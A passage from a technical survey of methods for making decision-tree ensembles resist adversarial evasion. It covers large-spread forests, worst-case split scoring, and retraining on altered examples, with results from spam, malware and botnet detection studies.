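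2. Find the remaining tree with the fewest attributes that break the condition, and add it.
3. Wherever two thresholds are too close, lower the smaller one and raise the larger one by the same random amount. Repeat until no conflicts remain or the algorithm has made 100 or 500 passes.
4. If conflicts remain, discard the new tree. Continue until the forest has enough trees or none are left to try.

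Moving two thresholds apart can bring one of them too close to a third. With k = 2, thresholds must be more than 4 apart. Starting from 10, 12 and 17, the algorithm might move the first two by 1.5 each, to 8.5 and 13.5. Now 13.5 is too close to 17, so it moves these two by 1 each, to 12.5 and 18. That leaves the first two exactly 4 apart, so it moves them by another 1 each. The thresholds are then 7.5, 13.5 and 18, which are all far enough apart. An input with the value 11 stays on the same side of every threshold, but an input with the value 9 is now on the other side in tree 1. The leaves keep their old predictions, so such moves can reduce clean accuracy.

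The condition also limits how many trees can use an attribute. If the attribute's thresholds lie between 0 and 1, at most 34 trees can use it when k = 0.015, five when k = 0.1, two when k = 0.3, and one when k is 0.5 or more.

To make training easier, the algorithm can divide the attributes into groups and build a large-spread forest on each. For example, four groups can each supply 25 trees for a forest of 100. This helped on some data sets, mainly with larger forests, but it again leaves each tree with fewer attributes.

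### Accuracy and checking time

Calzavara and colleagues compared ordinary and large-spread forests on four data sets, using L-infinity budgets. The table shows the results for forests of 101 trees with a maximum depth of 6 at the largest budget tested. Some figures are ranges because SILVA, the checker for ordinary forests, could not give a definite result for every input within one second.

| Data set | Budget | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, large-spread | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, large-spread |
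|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and dresses | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| Malware | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

The large-spread forest did extremely well on the digits, but on web spam it lost nine points of clean accuracy and gained only one point of robust accuracy. Many web spam attributes are nearly always close to 0, so their thresholds crowd together and the algorithm has to move them a long way relative to the data. A smaller large-spread forest, with 25 trees of depth 4, has fewer thresholds to separate and did better on both measures, with 89% clean accuracy and 85% robust accuracy.

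The forests became more robust partly because they relied on different attributes. The large-spread malware forest relied more on categorical or ordinal attributes and less on a few continuous ones. A small change is less likely to cross a threshold when the values on either side are far apart.

On the digits, the new check took 129 seconds for the whole test set of about 4,200 images and used 0.03 GB of memory. SILVA took 14,448 seconds, used up to 64 GB, and left 190 images unresolved with a limit of one minute per image. With ten minutes per image, it still left 166 unresolved. The two tools checked different forests because the new check is valid only for large-spread ones.

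Training usually took less than three minutes, but the largest web spam forest took about half an hour. Training can fail if the algorithm can't fit enough trees into the forest.

### Large-spread boosted trees

A voting forest is easy to check because every vote counts the same, so the attacker should always start with the trees whose votes take the smallest perturbation to change. In a boosted model, each tree adds a score of a different size, so the attacker has to weigh how much a change shifts the total against how much perturbation it needs. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2025), Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues show how this affects the check.

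Under L-infinity distance, each attribute can change by up to the full budget, regardless of changes to the others. The check finds the most damaging reachable leaf in each tree and adds up the resulting changes in score. This takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

Under L0, L1 or L2 distance, every attack uses part of a shared budget. Suppose the attacker can change two attributes and has to lower the model's score by 0.55:

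| Tree | Attributes the attack must change | Reduction in score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 |

Attacking tree 1 has the largest single effect but isn't enough, and attacking trees 2 and 3 lowers the score by 0.6. Choosing the best combination is a version of the knapsack problem, packing the most valuable items within a weight limit. The paper proves that checking remains NP-hard for these distances even when the thresholds are far apart. A random forest that averages probabilities has the same trade-off because its trees also contribute different amounts.

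Small L0 budgets are still manageable in practice. The paper's method builds a table of the best reduction for each number of trees and each number of changes. This takes time proportional to m × k × 2^D, where D is the maximum depth. For L1 and L2, the method rounds the sizes of the changes to a fixed number of decimal places, and the running time can grow quickly as the precision increases. Rounding in the attacker's favour keeps the certificates valid but may leave some safe inputs uncertified.

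When a tree uses a threshold on an attribute, the training algorithm prevents later trees from using thresholds within 2k of it on the same attribute. It doesn't move thresholds afterwards. With the L0 distance, which doesn't depend on the size of a change, later trees can't use the attribute at all. The table shows some of the results.

| Data set | Distance and budget | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, large-spread | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, large-spread |
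|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and dresses | L-infinity, 0.015 | 97% | 97% | 47–89% | 88% |
| T-shirts and dresses | L1, 0.15 | 97% | 96% | 72% | 66% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | L0, 3 pixels | 99% | 99% | 23–65% | 96% |
| Web spam | L-infinity, 0.0008 | 99% | 99% | 61–97% | 96% |
| Web spam | L0, 3 attributes | 99% | 96% | Unknown | 79% |

On the digits, the large-spread model was clearly harder to evade. In the two L-infinity rows, the ranges for the ordinary models are so wide that either model could be more robust. On the clothing images under L1 distance, the large-spread model was easier to evade, which the paper attributes to that model's smaller size. The researchers had chosen the settings only for accuracy on clean data.

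The boosted models lost much less clean accuracy than the voting forests. On web spam with an L-infinity budget of 0.0006, the large-spread boosted model had a clean accuracy of 99% and a robust accuracy of 97%, compared with 85% and 82% for the forest of 101 trees. The paper attributes this difference to boosting, in which later trees compensate for the weaknesses of earlier ones. The training method may also matter, because forbidding close thresholds during growth lets each tree fit the data with the thresholds it will keep. Calzavara and colleagues mentioned a similar option for voting forests in 2023 but did not test it.

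### Which attacker each design suits

| | Partitioned forest | Large-spread voting forest |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Changes up to b attributes by any amount | Changes attributes within a total distance of k |
| Trees that one attribute can affect | At most one per round | At most one for a given input |
| Known before any check | The most trees an attacker can reach | That an exact check will be fast |
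| Check | Fast lower bound on robust accuracy, with brute force for unresolved inputs | Exact |
| Main cost | Fewer attributes per tree | Thresholds that fit the data less well |
| Poorly suited data | Few informative attributes | Important attributes whose values crowd together |

A partitioned forest with only one round is also a large-spread forest for any k, because its trees share no attributes. The fast exact check therefore works on it, but the forest has only 2b + 1 trees. Adding rounds makes the vote more accurate, but it reuses the attributes and usually breaks the large-spread condition that the exact check needs.

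The two designs also respond differently when the builder underestimates the attacker. In a partitioned forest, each additional changed attribute can affect at most r more trees, so an input with a large vote margin may still be safe. In a large-spread forest, a larger budget can bring two trees' thresholds within reach of the same value. The separate attacks may then conflict, so the fast check is no longer exact. The builder has to use a slower check for ordinary forests or retrain with a larger k, which requires wider gaps between the thresholds.

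## Choosing splits that hold when inputs are changed

Large-spread forests keep the thresholds of different trees apart, but a threshold can still lie close to many of the inputs it separates, so a small change moves those inputs to the wrong side. To avoid this, several training methods judge each candidate split by how well it would separate the classes after an attack. The rest of random forest training can stay the same, including the bootstrap samples and the random choice of attributes at each split.

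### Why the best split may be easy to cross

In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten points that have two attributes. A threshold on the second attribute classifies eight points correctly, but all ten lie close enough to it for an attacker to push them across. By moving only the eight correctly classified points, the attacker reduces the accuracy from 0.8 to 0. A threshold on the first attribute is less accurate without an attack, but seven points stay on the correct side when the attacker can move points by the same amount, so its accuracy under attack is 0.7.

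The ten emails from the beginning show the same effect with Gini impurity. The ordinary algorithm chose the split on links over the one on dollar signs. Suppose a spammer can remove up to two links and lower the share of dollar signs by up to 0.2 percentage points. The three spam emails above the link threshold have four or five links, so all three can cross it. Of the four spam emails above the dollar-sign threshold, only one is close enough to cross it.

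| Split | Improvement without an attack | Groups after the worst attack | Improvement after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 3 links | 0.21 | 5 legitimate and 5 spam; none | 0 |
| Dollar signs at most 0.5% of characters | 0.18 | 4 legitimate and 2 spam; 1 legitimate and 3 spam | 0.08 |

A robust algorithm would choose the split on dollar signs.

### Scoring a split by its worst case

Chen and colleagues turn this idea into a max-min score. They scale every attribute to run from 0 to 1 and assume that the attacker can change each one by up to ε. For a split on attribute j at threshold η, the robust score is

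RS(j, η) = min S(j, η, I′)

where S is the ordinary score, such as the improvement in impurity. The minimum covers every set I′ that the attacker can produce by changing the training examples at that point in the tree. The algorithm then chooses the j and η with the highest robust score. With ε = 0, this is ordinary training.

Only examples whose value of attribute j is within ε of the threshold η can cross it. Chen and colleagues call these examples the ambiguity set. If the set contains 20 examples, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to distribute them between the two sides, and an algorithm that searched them all would have to repeat the search for every threshold of every attribute.

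Information gain and Gini impurity depend only on how many examples of each class fall on each side of the split. With ten spam and ten legitimate emails in the ambiguity set, that leaves 11 × 11 = 121 combinations. Chen and colleagues prove that moving an example lowers the score when it brings the share of all spam that is on the left closer to the share of all legitimate email that is on the left. When the two shares are equal, the split does not separate the classes. The algorithm therefore narrows the search further by looking for the combination that brings the two shares closest together. Even so, the time per split grows with the square of the number of examples.

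In boosted trees, each example has its own effect on the score, so counting classes is not enough. Here Chen and colleagues check only four cases and take the lowest score:

1. No example moves.
2. All ambiguous examples go to the left.
3. All of them go to the right.
4. All of them switch sides.

This is fast, but it can miss the worst case. Suppose that only the four spam emails above the dollar-sign threshold could cross it. If all four cross, there are 4 legitimate and 5 spam emails below the threshold and 1 legitimate email above it, and the impurity is 0.44. If only three cross, each group is half spam, and the impurity is 0.5. Scored on the four cases, the split would show an improvement of 0.06, although an attacker can reduce that improvement to zero.

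### Random forests with robust splits

Chen and colleagues tested robust splits in random forests on three data sets. Each tree used half the training data and half the attributes. They used the exact method by Kantchelian's team to measure evasion distances on 100 inputs per data set.

| | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Digits 2 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 60 | 60 | 1,000 |
| ε in training | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
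| Maximum depth, ordinary | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Maximum depth, robust | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Accuracy, ordinary | 99.3% | 76.0% | 98.3% |
| Accuracy, robust | 99.3% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| Average minimal L-infinity distance, ordinary | 0.244 | 0.072 | 0.121 |
| Average minimal L-infinity distance, robust | 0.396 | 0.154 | 0.341 |

The attacker needed changes 1.6 to 2.8 times as large to evade the robust forests as to evade the ordinary ones, and accuracy was almost the same. The average sizes of these changes are reasonably comparable because both kinds of forest made about the same number of errors on unaltered inputs. The robust forests also had deeper trees on two of the three data sets, but on the third, diabetes, the depth was the same and the average change needed still doubled.

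Robust splits do not always reduce accuracy. On the Ionosphere radar data, a single robust tree classified 98.6% of the test inputs correctly, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary tree, but the test set has only 70 inputs, so the gain amounts to four of them. The average minimal distance rose from 0.096 for the ordinary tree to 0.358 for the robust one. Chen and colleagues suggest that thresholds with few examples nearby are also less sensitive to random noise in the training data.

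Some of the boosted models lost more accuracy. On cod-rna, a set of genetic sequences, training with ε = 0.2 lowered accuracy from 96.5% to 88.0% and raised the minimal distance only from 0.034 to 0.054. The training allowed for input changes far larger than the resulting model could resist.

### Carrying the attacker's options down the tree

The max-min score judges each split separately, but an attacker sees the finished tree. A later split may give the attacker a better option than those considered when the earlier split was chosen. *Treant*, by Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, addresses this problem and replaces the four cases with a calculation that covers every way of distributing the ambiguous examples.

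One algorithm sorts the examples at each split into three groups: those that always go left, those that always go right, and those that the attacker can send either way. It then chooses the predictions of the two new leaves to minimize the total loss, a measure of prediction error. For each example in the third group, it counts the higher of the two possible losses. For common loss functions, standard numerical software can solve this problem efficiently.

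Calzavara and colleagues illustrate the method with seven examples whose correct values are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The loss is the sum of squared errors. Only the example with the value 0 can cross the first threshold.

| Tree | Predictions | Loss under the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary split | −1 and 2 | 5.00 |
| One robust split | −1.5 and 1.6 | 3.70 |
| Robust split, with the right group split again | −1.5, 1 and 2 | 3.75 |
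| The same, with a constraint on the new leaves | −1.5, 1.5 and 2 | 3.00 |

With one robust split, the attacker does the most damage by pushing the movable example to the right, so the algorithm places it in the right group. Splitting that group again gives the example a prediction of 1, for a squared error of 1. The total loss would fall to 2.5 if the example stayed on the right. But the attacker can now leave it on the left, where the prediction of −1.5 gives a squared error of 2.25. The total loss is then 3.75, slightly higher than before the extra split.

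The algorithm prevents this by passing a constraint down to the right branch. The example's loss there must be at least 2.25 whatever splits follow, so the attacker gains nothing by moving the example to the left branch. The new leaf must therefore predict at least 1.5. This worsens the prediction for the movable example but improves it for another example in the same leaf, and the total loss falls to 3.00. Calzavara and colleagues call this property attack invariance. However, the constraints exclude some trees that might have been useful.

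The attacker in *Treant* changes inputs by applying rules from a list, each with a cost, until the budget runs out. For loan data, one rule shortens a reported payment delay by one month and another raises the amount of credit by 20,000 Taiwan dollars, each at a cost of 10. Rules can also be limited to one direction of change or to certain values.

A random forest can use these trees directly. Each tree is trained as if the attacker could use the whole budget against that tree alone, but an attacker has to fool a majority of the trees with the same change. The trees are therefore trained against a stronger attacker than the forest will face, which may reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs.

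Calzavara and colleagues compared a forest of such trees with Chen and colleagues' robust trees and with adversarial boosting, which trains boosted trees on generated attacks. They trained and tested the models with the same attack budget and searched exhaustively for the best attack. They report accuracy and AUC, the chance that a model gives a random positive input a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows both measures under attack at the largest budget for each data set.

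| Data set | Share of the larger class | Adversarial boosting, accuracy and AUC | Robust trees, accuracy and AUC | *Treant* forest, accuracy and AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 75% | 79%, 0.79 | 74%, 0.53 | 84%, 0.89 |
| Wine quality | 63% | 70%, 0.76 | 65%, 0.71 | 73%, 0.80 |
| Credit default | 78% | 78%, 0.62 | 81%, 0.72 | 81%, 0.74 |
| Malware | 96% | 88%, 0.94 | 94%, 0.97 | 95%, 0.97 |

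The *Treant* forest did best on the census and wine data, and about as well as the robust trees on credit default and malware. The accuracy figures need careful interpretation, because a model that always predicts the larger class gets 78% on credit default and 96% on malware, whatever the attacker does.

Part of the advantage over adversarial boosting may come from using a forest. In the same study, ordinary forests usually lost less performance under attack than ordinary boosted trees. On the wine data, an attacker with half the largest budget lowered the forest's AUC by 16% to 28% and the boosted trees' AUC by 26% to 41%.

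### Calculating the worst impurity directly

*Adversarially Robust Decision Trees Against User-Specified Threat Models* (Vos, 2020) presents a faster way to calculate the worst-case Gini impurity. Vos and Sicco Verwer later published the method as GROOT. It scores splits by their adversarial Gini impurity, the highest impurity that the attacker can cause by moving examples across the threshold. As the attacker moves more examples, the impurity rises to a single peak and then falls, so a formula can find, without a search, how many moved examples maximize it.

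Take an attacker who changes only spam. If the two sides of a split contain b₁ and b₂ legitimate emails, and there are M spam emails in total, the impurity is highest when the first side contains

M × b₁ / (b₁ + b₂)

spam emails, because both sides then have the same proportion of spam. For the dollar-sign split, this is 5 × 4/5 = 4. One spam email is already on that side, so the attacker would like to move three more. If only one can cross, the worst case is to move that one, which gives the improvement of 0.08 in the first table. If all four can cross, the formula finds that moving three does the most damage, the case that the four-case check missed.

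The user can limit how much each attribute can change or allow changes in only one direction. Another setting, ρ, limits the fraction of examples that the attacker is assumed to move, since most real inputs do not come from attackers. With ρ = 0.5, only two of the four spam emails could cross the dollar-sign threshold. Lowering ρ favours accuracy on unaltered inputs over robustness.

Vos reports that his algorithm for single trees is about 100 times faster than existing methods. When the attacker can move examples of every class, its accuracy under attack averaged 4.3% higher than *Treant*'s. He also built forests with a version that tries to keep error rates similar for different groups of people, and found that single trees performed about as well as the forests. His study therefore gives little evidence that combining such trees adds robustness, though the fairness requirement may have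 limited the forests.

### A separate cost for each attribute and direction

Using a single ε treats every attribute as equally easy to raise or lower. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) instead let the builder set separate limits on how far an attacker can lower (l) and raise (h) each attribute. Only examples whose value is between η − h and η + l can then cross a threshold η. If spammers can easily add hashtags but lose reach by removing them, the builder of a spam filter can set a large h and a small l for the number of hashtags.

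The method also searches for the worst case differently, taking the movable examples one by one and placing each on whichever side makes the split worse. In the dollar-sign example with four movable spam emails, this puts three of them on the "legitimate" side, which is the true worst case. The method is still an approximation because the result can depend on the order of the examples. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared it with the earlier approximation on more than 1.2 million splits from four data sets. The new method found a more damaging case in 88% to 99.7% of the splits, depending on the data set, and a less damaging one in up to 8.6%.

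They tested random forests with the same ε for every attribute, so these results show the effect of the new search, not of varying ε between attributes. For each data set and method, they tried 20 to 100 trees with maximum depths of 4 to 14 and kept the forest with the highest accuracy on held-out data.

| Data set | ε | Accuracy: ordinary, earlier method, new method | Average minimal L-infinity distance: ordinary, earlier method, new method |
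|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 99.3%, 99.3%, 98.5% | 0.238, 0.349, 0.387 |
| cod-rna | 0.03 | 96.5%, 92.6%, 89.4% | 0.033, 0.051, 0.068 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.03 | 97.9%, 93.9%, 92.3% | 0.028, 0.054, 0.111 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 99.4%, 99.3%, 99.4% | 0.041, 0.190, 0.266 |

The new method increased the distance by a factor of 1.6 to 6.4 over ordinary forests and 1.1 to 2.1 over the earlier method. (The paper gives an average factor of 1.7 for the second comparison, but the four rows of its table average about 1.5.) The digits forest became much harder to evade without losing accuracy, but the cod-rna forest's accuracy fell by seven percentage points.

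The result on ijcnn1 is much worse than its accuracy suggests. This data set records whether a physical system is firing normally or misfiring, and 90.5% of the test inputs belong to the negative class. The new forest had an AUC of only 0.749. Its accuracy of 92.3% is less than two points above that of a model that always answers "negative", and it wrongly called only 0.08% of the negative inputs positive. From these figures, one can work out how many of the positive inputs each forest detected:

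| ijcnn1 forest | Positive inputs detected |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 92% |
| Earlier robust method | About 43% |
| New robust method | About 19% |

The forest became harder to evade mainly because it rarely predicted the positive class. About 98% of its correct predictions were on negative inputs, so the average distance mostly measures how hard it is to cause a false alarm. Robust accuracy has the same weakness here, because a model that always predicts the negative class scores 90.5% under any attack. If the positive class were malware, this forest would miss four in five malicious files even without an attack. Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite it as a reason to use costs that fit the attributes.

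They tested separate costs on a filter for spam links on Twitter, using boosted trees. They sorted the filter's 25 attributes by how hard each would be for a spammer to raise or lower. For example, spammers use compromised machines all over the world, so they can't easily shorten the distance that a chain of redirected links travels. The last column of the table is the average cost of evasion. It adds up the attacker's changes, counting an easy change once and a harder one two or four times, and ruling out the hardest changes.

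| Boosted model | Accuracy | False alarms | Cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 |
| Same limit for all attributes, 0.03 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 |
| Same limit for all attributes, 0.1 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 |
| Separate limits, 0.03 to 0.09 | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.104 |
| Separate limits, 0 to 0.12 | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 |

The first model with separate limits was better than the model with a uniform limit of 0.03 on all three measures. A uniform limit of 0.1 made evasion even harder, but it produced 12% false alarms. Separate limits therefore did more to improve the trade-off between robustness and accuracy than to raise the maximum robustness. They still produced three times as many false alarms as the ordinary model, which could be unacceptable for a filter that handles millions of legitimate messages.

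Wider limits did not reliably increase the evasion cost. In the family of models with limits from 0 to 0.12, raising the largest limit to 0.32 reduced the evasion cost from 0.106 to 0.034. The robust models also had more and deeper trees than the ordinary model (150 trees of depth up to 24, compared with 30 of depth 8), so the tenfold increase in evasion cost may not come from the splits alone.

### Split rules without a simulated attack

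All of these methods require the builder to state in advance what the attacker can do. Buijs tried to improve robustness without simulating an attack at any split. His attacker has no fixed budget, and he measured the L1 distance needed for evasion. He identified three factors that he believed contribute to a tree's robustness:

- **Attribute frequency:** which attributes the tree uses for its splits. The attacker can ignore an attribute that the tree never tests.
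- **Distance between leaves:** how far the malicious leaves are from the regions where the tree predicts "benign". This is the distance a malicious input has to cover.
- **Malicious samples in benign regions:** the share of malicious training examples that end up where the tree predicts "benign". These examples already evade the tree without any change.

He proposed two split rules based on these factors. One favors splits that leave few malicious examples in benign regions, and the other favors splits that keep malicious examples far from those regions.

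Neither rule works well alone. In the ten-email example, the split on links leaves two spam emails on the "legitimate" side and the split on dollar signs leaves one, so dollar signs score better on the first rule. But a split that puts nearly every email on the "spam" side would score even better, and it would block most legitimate mail. Buijs therefore combined each rule with Gini impurity. In one version, the builder controls the balance between the two by setting a minimum threshold by hand, and in the other, the algorithm searches for the balance automatically.

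Every combination made the models more robust, at varying costs in accuracy. Buijs then compared his best approach with the method by Vos, which simulates attacks during training:

| Model | Accuracy compared with Vos's method | Robustness compared with Vos's method |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 3.17% better | 5.5% lower |
| Random forest | 2.37% better | 2.87% better |

Averaged over several data sets, simulating attacks made a single tree more robust but less accurate than the simpler approach did. In a forest, the simpler approach was slightly better on both measures. The differences are small, but one possible explanation is that a forest already averages out some of the weak splits in its trees, so calculating the worst case precisely for each split adds less.

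Buijs also found that Vos's method did not seem to affect all three factors. If so, combining the two approaches might produce more robust forests than either does alone.

### Gains over depth and number of trees

Robust splits can do much more for a forest than changing its depth and number of trees, at least on images. Two of the studies used the digits 2 and 6 with the same scale and the same exact attack, so their forests can be compared roughly:

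| Study | Trees, maximum depth | Splits | Accuracy | Average minimal L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | 20, depth 14 | Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.041 |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,000, depth 4 | Ordinary | 98.3% | 0.121 |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | 100, depth 14 | Robust | 99.4% | 0.266 |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,000, depth 6 | Robust | 98.6% | 0.341 |

Of the two ordinary forests, the one with more, shallower trees had about three times the distance but was one percentage point less accurate. At depth 14, robust splits increased the distance more than sixfold with no loss of accuracy. The forest with both robust splits and fairly shallow trees had the largest distance. The studies also differed in software and sampling, so the table can't show exactly how much each choice contributed.

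The results on boosted trees are consistent with the depth experiment by Chen and colleagues. On all ten digits, increasing the number of trees from 20 to 200 raised the average distance found by a black-box attack from 0.033 to 0.072 in the ordinary model. The robust model already had a distance of 0.330 with 20 trees.

Robust splits help less on tables with few attributes. On the breast cancer data, three ordinary forests, including one tested by Zhang's team, had average minimal distances of 0.238, 0.244 and 0.332. Forests with robust splits reached 0.387 and 0.396, so the differences between ordinary forests were more than half as large as the gain from robust splits. On cod-rna, robust splits doubled a very small distance and lowered accuracy by seven points.

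The published comparisons probably also overstate the benefit of robust splits somewhat, because Chen, Wang and colleagues chose the depth and number of trees of every forest for clean accuracy. An ordinary forest tuned for robust accuracy might have performed closer to the robust ones. A fair test would give both kinds of forest the same range of depths and tree counts, choose each for its robust accuracy at a fixed budget, and report how many inputs of each class it still detects.

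The choice of ε matters as much as the choice of method. When Chen, Wang and colleagues trained forests on cod-rna with the earlier method, the best accuracy on held-out data was 79.5% with ε = 0.2 and 91% with ε = 0.03. Two thirds of the examples belong to one class, so the forest trained with ε = 0.2 was only about 13 points more accurate than always predicting that class.

Robust splits do little against an attacker who can change any attribute by any amount. Every example can then cross every threshold, so every split has a robust score of about zero and the algorithm has no basis for choosing one. Partitioned forests are better suited to this attacker. If the attacker can change only some attributes freely, a robust score makes the trees avoid those attributes and rely on the others, which works only if the others contain enough information to tell the classes apart.

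## Retraining on altered examples and repairing trained trees

Robust splits require a special training algorithm. A builder can keep an ordinary algorithm and change its training data instead, by attacking a trained model and adding the altered inputs to the data with their correct labels. How well this works depends on the attack and on whether the model is a forest or a set of boosted trees. A builder can also leave training unchanged and add tests to the finished trees.

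### How altered examples change a tree

Suppose the legitimate emails in the training data have at most 3 links and the spam emails have at least 8. Many tree algorithms put the threshold halfway, at 5.5. A spammer whose email has 8 links can evade the filter by removing 3. If the builder adds this altered email to the data, labelled as spam, the gap between the classes runs from 3 to 5 links and the threshold moves to 4, so the spammer has to remove 4 links instead of 3.

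New examples can also lead the algorithm to a different attribute. In the ten-email example, the spammer could push three spam emails across the link threshold. Suppose the builder adds altered copies of these emails, and that all three also lie above the dollar-sign threshold:

| Split | Left group with the copies | Right group with the copies | Improvement without the copies | Improvement with the copies |
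|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 3 links | 5 legitimate, 5 spam | 0 legitimate, 3 spam | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Dollar signs at most 0.5% of characters | 4 legitimate, 1 spam | 1 legitimate, 7 spam | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The algorithm now chooses dollar signs, as a robust algorithm would. But it does so only because the copies have fewer links than the originals and the same share of dollar signs. A robust split accounts for every example that could cross the threshold, while retraining covers only the changes the attack happened to produce. The spammer can also attack the new tree, which has its own weak points.

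### Boosting can respond during training

Boosted trees suit this kind of training because each new tree is trained to correct the errors left by the sum of the earlier ones. Suppose a positive score means "spam" and an altered spam email scores −0.3. If the next tree adds 0.4 in the leaf that this email reaches, the model classifies it correctly. Most boosted models make smaller corrections, so this may take several trees. The builder can attack the model again after every tree and train the next one on the new altered examples.

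Each tree in a forest grows without information about how the others vote. If 40 of 100 trees classify the altered email as spam, the builder would need to add 21 trees that all vote "spam" to reverse the result, and nothing directs new trees towards this email. The builder therefore has to regrow the whole forest on the enlarged data. Each tree's bootstrap sample also leaves out about a third of the altered examples. The builder can then attack the new forest and repeat the process, growing another forest each time.

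### Adversarial boosting on handwritten digits

Kantchelian and colleagues used this approach, which they called adversarial boosting, on their boosted model for handwritten 2s and 6s. Before growing each tree, they ran their fast greedy attack on every training image, letting it change up to 28 of the 784 pixels. They chose 28 because the image's diagonal is 28 pixels long, and changing that many pixels can't make a 2 look like a 6 to a person.

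The researchers trained the next tree on both the original and the altered images. In the following round, they replaced the altered images with new ones made against the updated model. Over 1,000 rounds, they generated more than 11 million altered images, but never trained a tree on more than 24,000 images.

The model made too many errors with the original maximum depth of 4, so the limit was raised to 6. Its test error was then 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for the ordinary boosted model. The difference is one image out of 1,990, so the extra training did not noticeably reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

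Evading the hardened model required changing more pixels than evading any other model in the benchmark. But it was considerably easier to evade than the ordinary boosted model when the changes were measured by L1, L2 or L-infinity distance.

The second result is more certain than the first. The exact solver had not finished with the hardened model after a day, so the researchers limited it to an hour and used the best change it had found, which may be larger than the true minimum. The distances for the support vector machine, the previous leader, were also approximate, so the order of the two models in L0 distance could be wrong. For the other three distances, the solver found changes to the hardened model that were smaller than the true minimum for the ordinary one, and a better search could only widen the difference.

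Kantchelian and colleagues don't explain why the other distances fell. One possible reason is that the greedy attack can turn a pixel from white to black without extra penalty, so retraining on the altered images makes the trees rely on more pixels. But it doesn't prevent thresholds close to the pixels' normal values, so an attacker who shifts every pixel slightly could cross many thresholds at once. The greater depth may also have contributed by adding thresholds.

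Hardening a model against one kind of budget can therefore weaken it against another. A malware detector with yes-or-no attributes might benefit from training on L0 attacks, because attackers can't change those attributes by small amounts. The builder of a filter with continuous attributes would have to attack the retrained model under every distance that a real attacker might use.

### Retraining on the results of a random search

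Rajhans and Khawarev retrained random forests and XGBoost models on two of their security data sets. They used Square Attack, a random search guided by the model's scores, to alter training examples within a budget of 0.30 standard deviations per attribute. They added the altered copies, equal to 25% of the original training set, to the data with their correct labels and trained each model once more. The table gives the Robustness Index, the average accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30, with Square Attack also used for testing.

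| Data set and model | Index before | Index after | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing URL, XGBoost | 0.372 | 0.755 | −0.1 points |
| Phishing URL, random forest | 0.769 | 0.720 | −0.4 points |
| UNSW-NB15 network traffic, random forest | 0.184 | 0.340 | −0.7 points |

XGBoost gained the most, and on the phishing data it became about as hard to evade as the ordinary forest. On UNSW-NB15, XGBoost's index rose by only 0.075.

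The phishing forest became slightly easier to evade. Rajhans and Khawarev suggest that altered examples at the full budget were too extreme for a forest that already resisted the attack fairly well, and moved its boundary in a way that weakened it at moderate budgets. Training on large changes can miss smaller ones, as in the example with dollar signs. Suppose the boundary is at 2% and the attack lowers a spam email's share from 2.6% to 1.9%. A deep tree can put a narrow "spam" interval around 1.9% and leave the rest of the boundary where it was, so an email with exactly 2% still gets through. Rajhans and Khawarev recommend tuning the budget for the altered examples, but they didn't test smaller budgets on trees. For their neural network, they used a budget of 0.05, which raised the index by 0.08 to 0.12 and lowered clean accuracy by 2% to 4%.

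The harm to the phishing forest may also be partly due to chance. The ordinary forest had an index of 0.793 in the main experiment and 0.769 here, on the same data and under the same attack. That difference is half as large as the loss after retraining, and the retraining results come from single runs.

On UNSW-NB15, the forest's gain was specific to the attack used in training. Its index rose by 0.156 under Square Attack, by 0.006 under ZOO and not at all under HopSkipJump. The retrained XGBoost model improved under all three, by 0.075, 0.045 and 0.081 respectively, which is better evidence that its boundary had become more robust. Even under Square Attack, the retrained forest was far from secure, classifying 32% of the inputs correctly at a budget of 0.167 and 7% at 0.30.

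### Training a forest on another forest's votes

Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2019), in *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks*, changed the labels and added no altered examples. Their forest detects botnets, networks of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely. They argue that labelling all traffic as either fully benign or fully malicious makes a forest too rigid, and they adapted a method from neural networks called defensive distillation:

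1. Train an ordinary forest of 894 trees on the usual labels.
2. Run the training data through this forest and record the share of trees that vote "malicious". If 69% do, the new label is 0.69.
3. Train a second forest, with 1,352 trees, to predict these shares.
4. Use the second forest as the detector, and treat a prediction above 0.5 as malicious.

The new labels are probably closer to the old ones than the example suggests. A fully grown tree reproduces the label of nearly every example in its bootstrap sample, and each example is in about 63% of the samples. A malicious example should therefore rarely get a label much below 0.63, so the first forest softens the labels of unusual examples but seldom reverses them.

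The researchers used CTU-13, a collection of more than 20 million network flows recorded at the Czech Technical University. A flow summarizes one connection, with attributes such as its duration, ports and number of bytes sent. They trained a separate detector for each of six botnet families, with 20 benign flows for every malicious one, and kept 20% of the malicious flows for testing.

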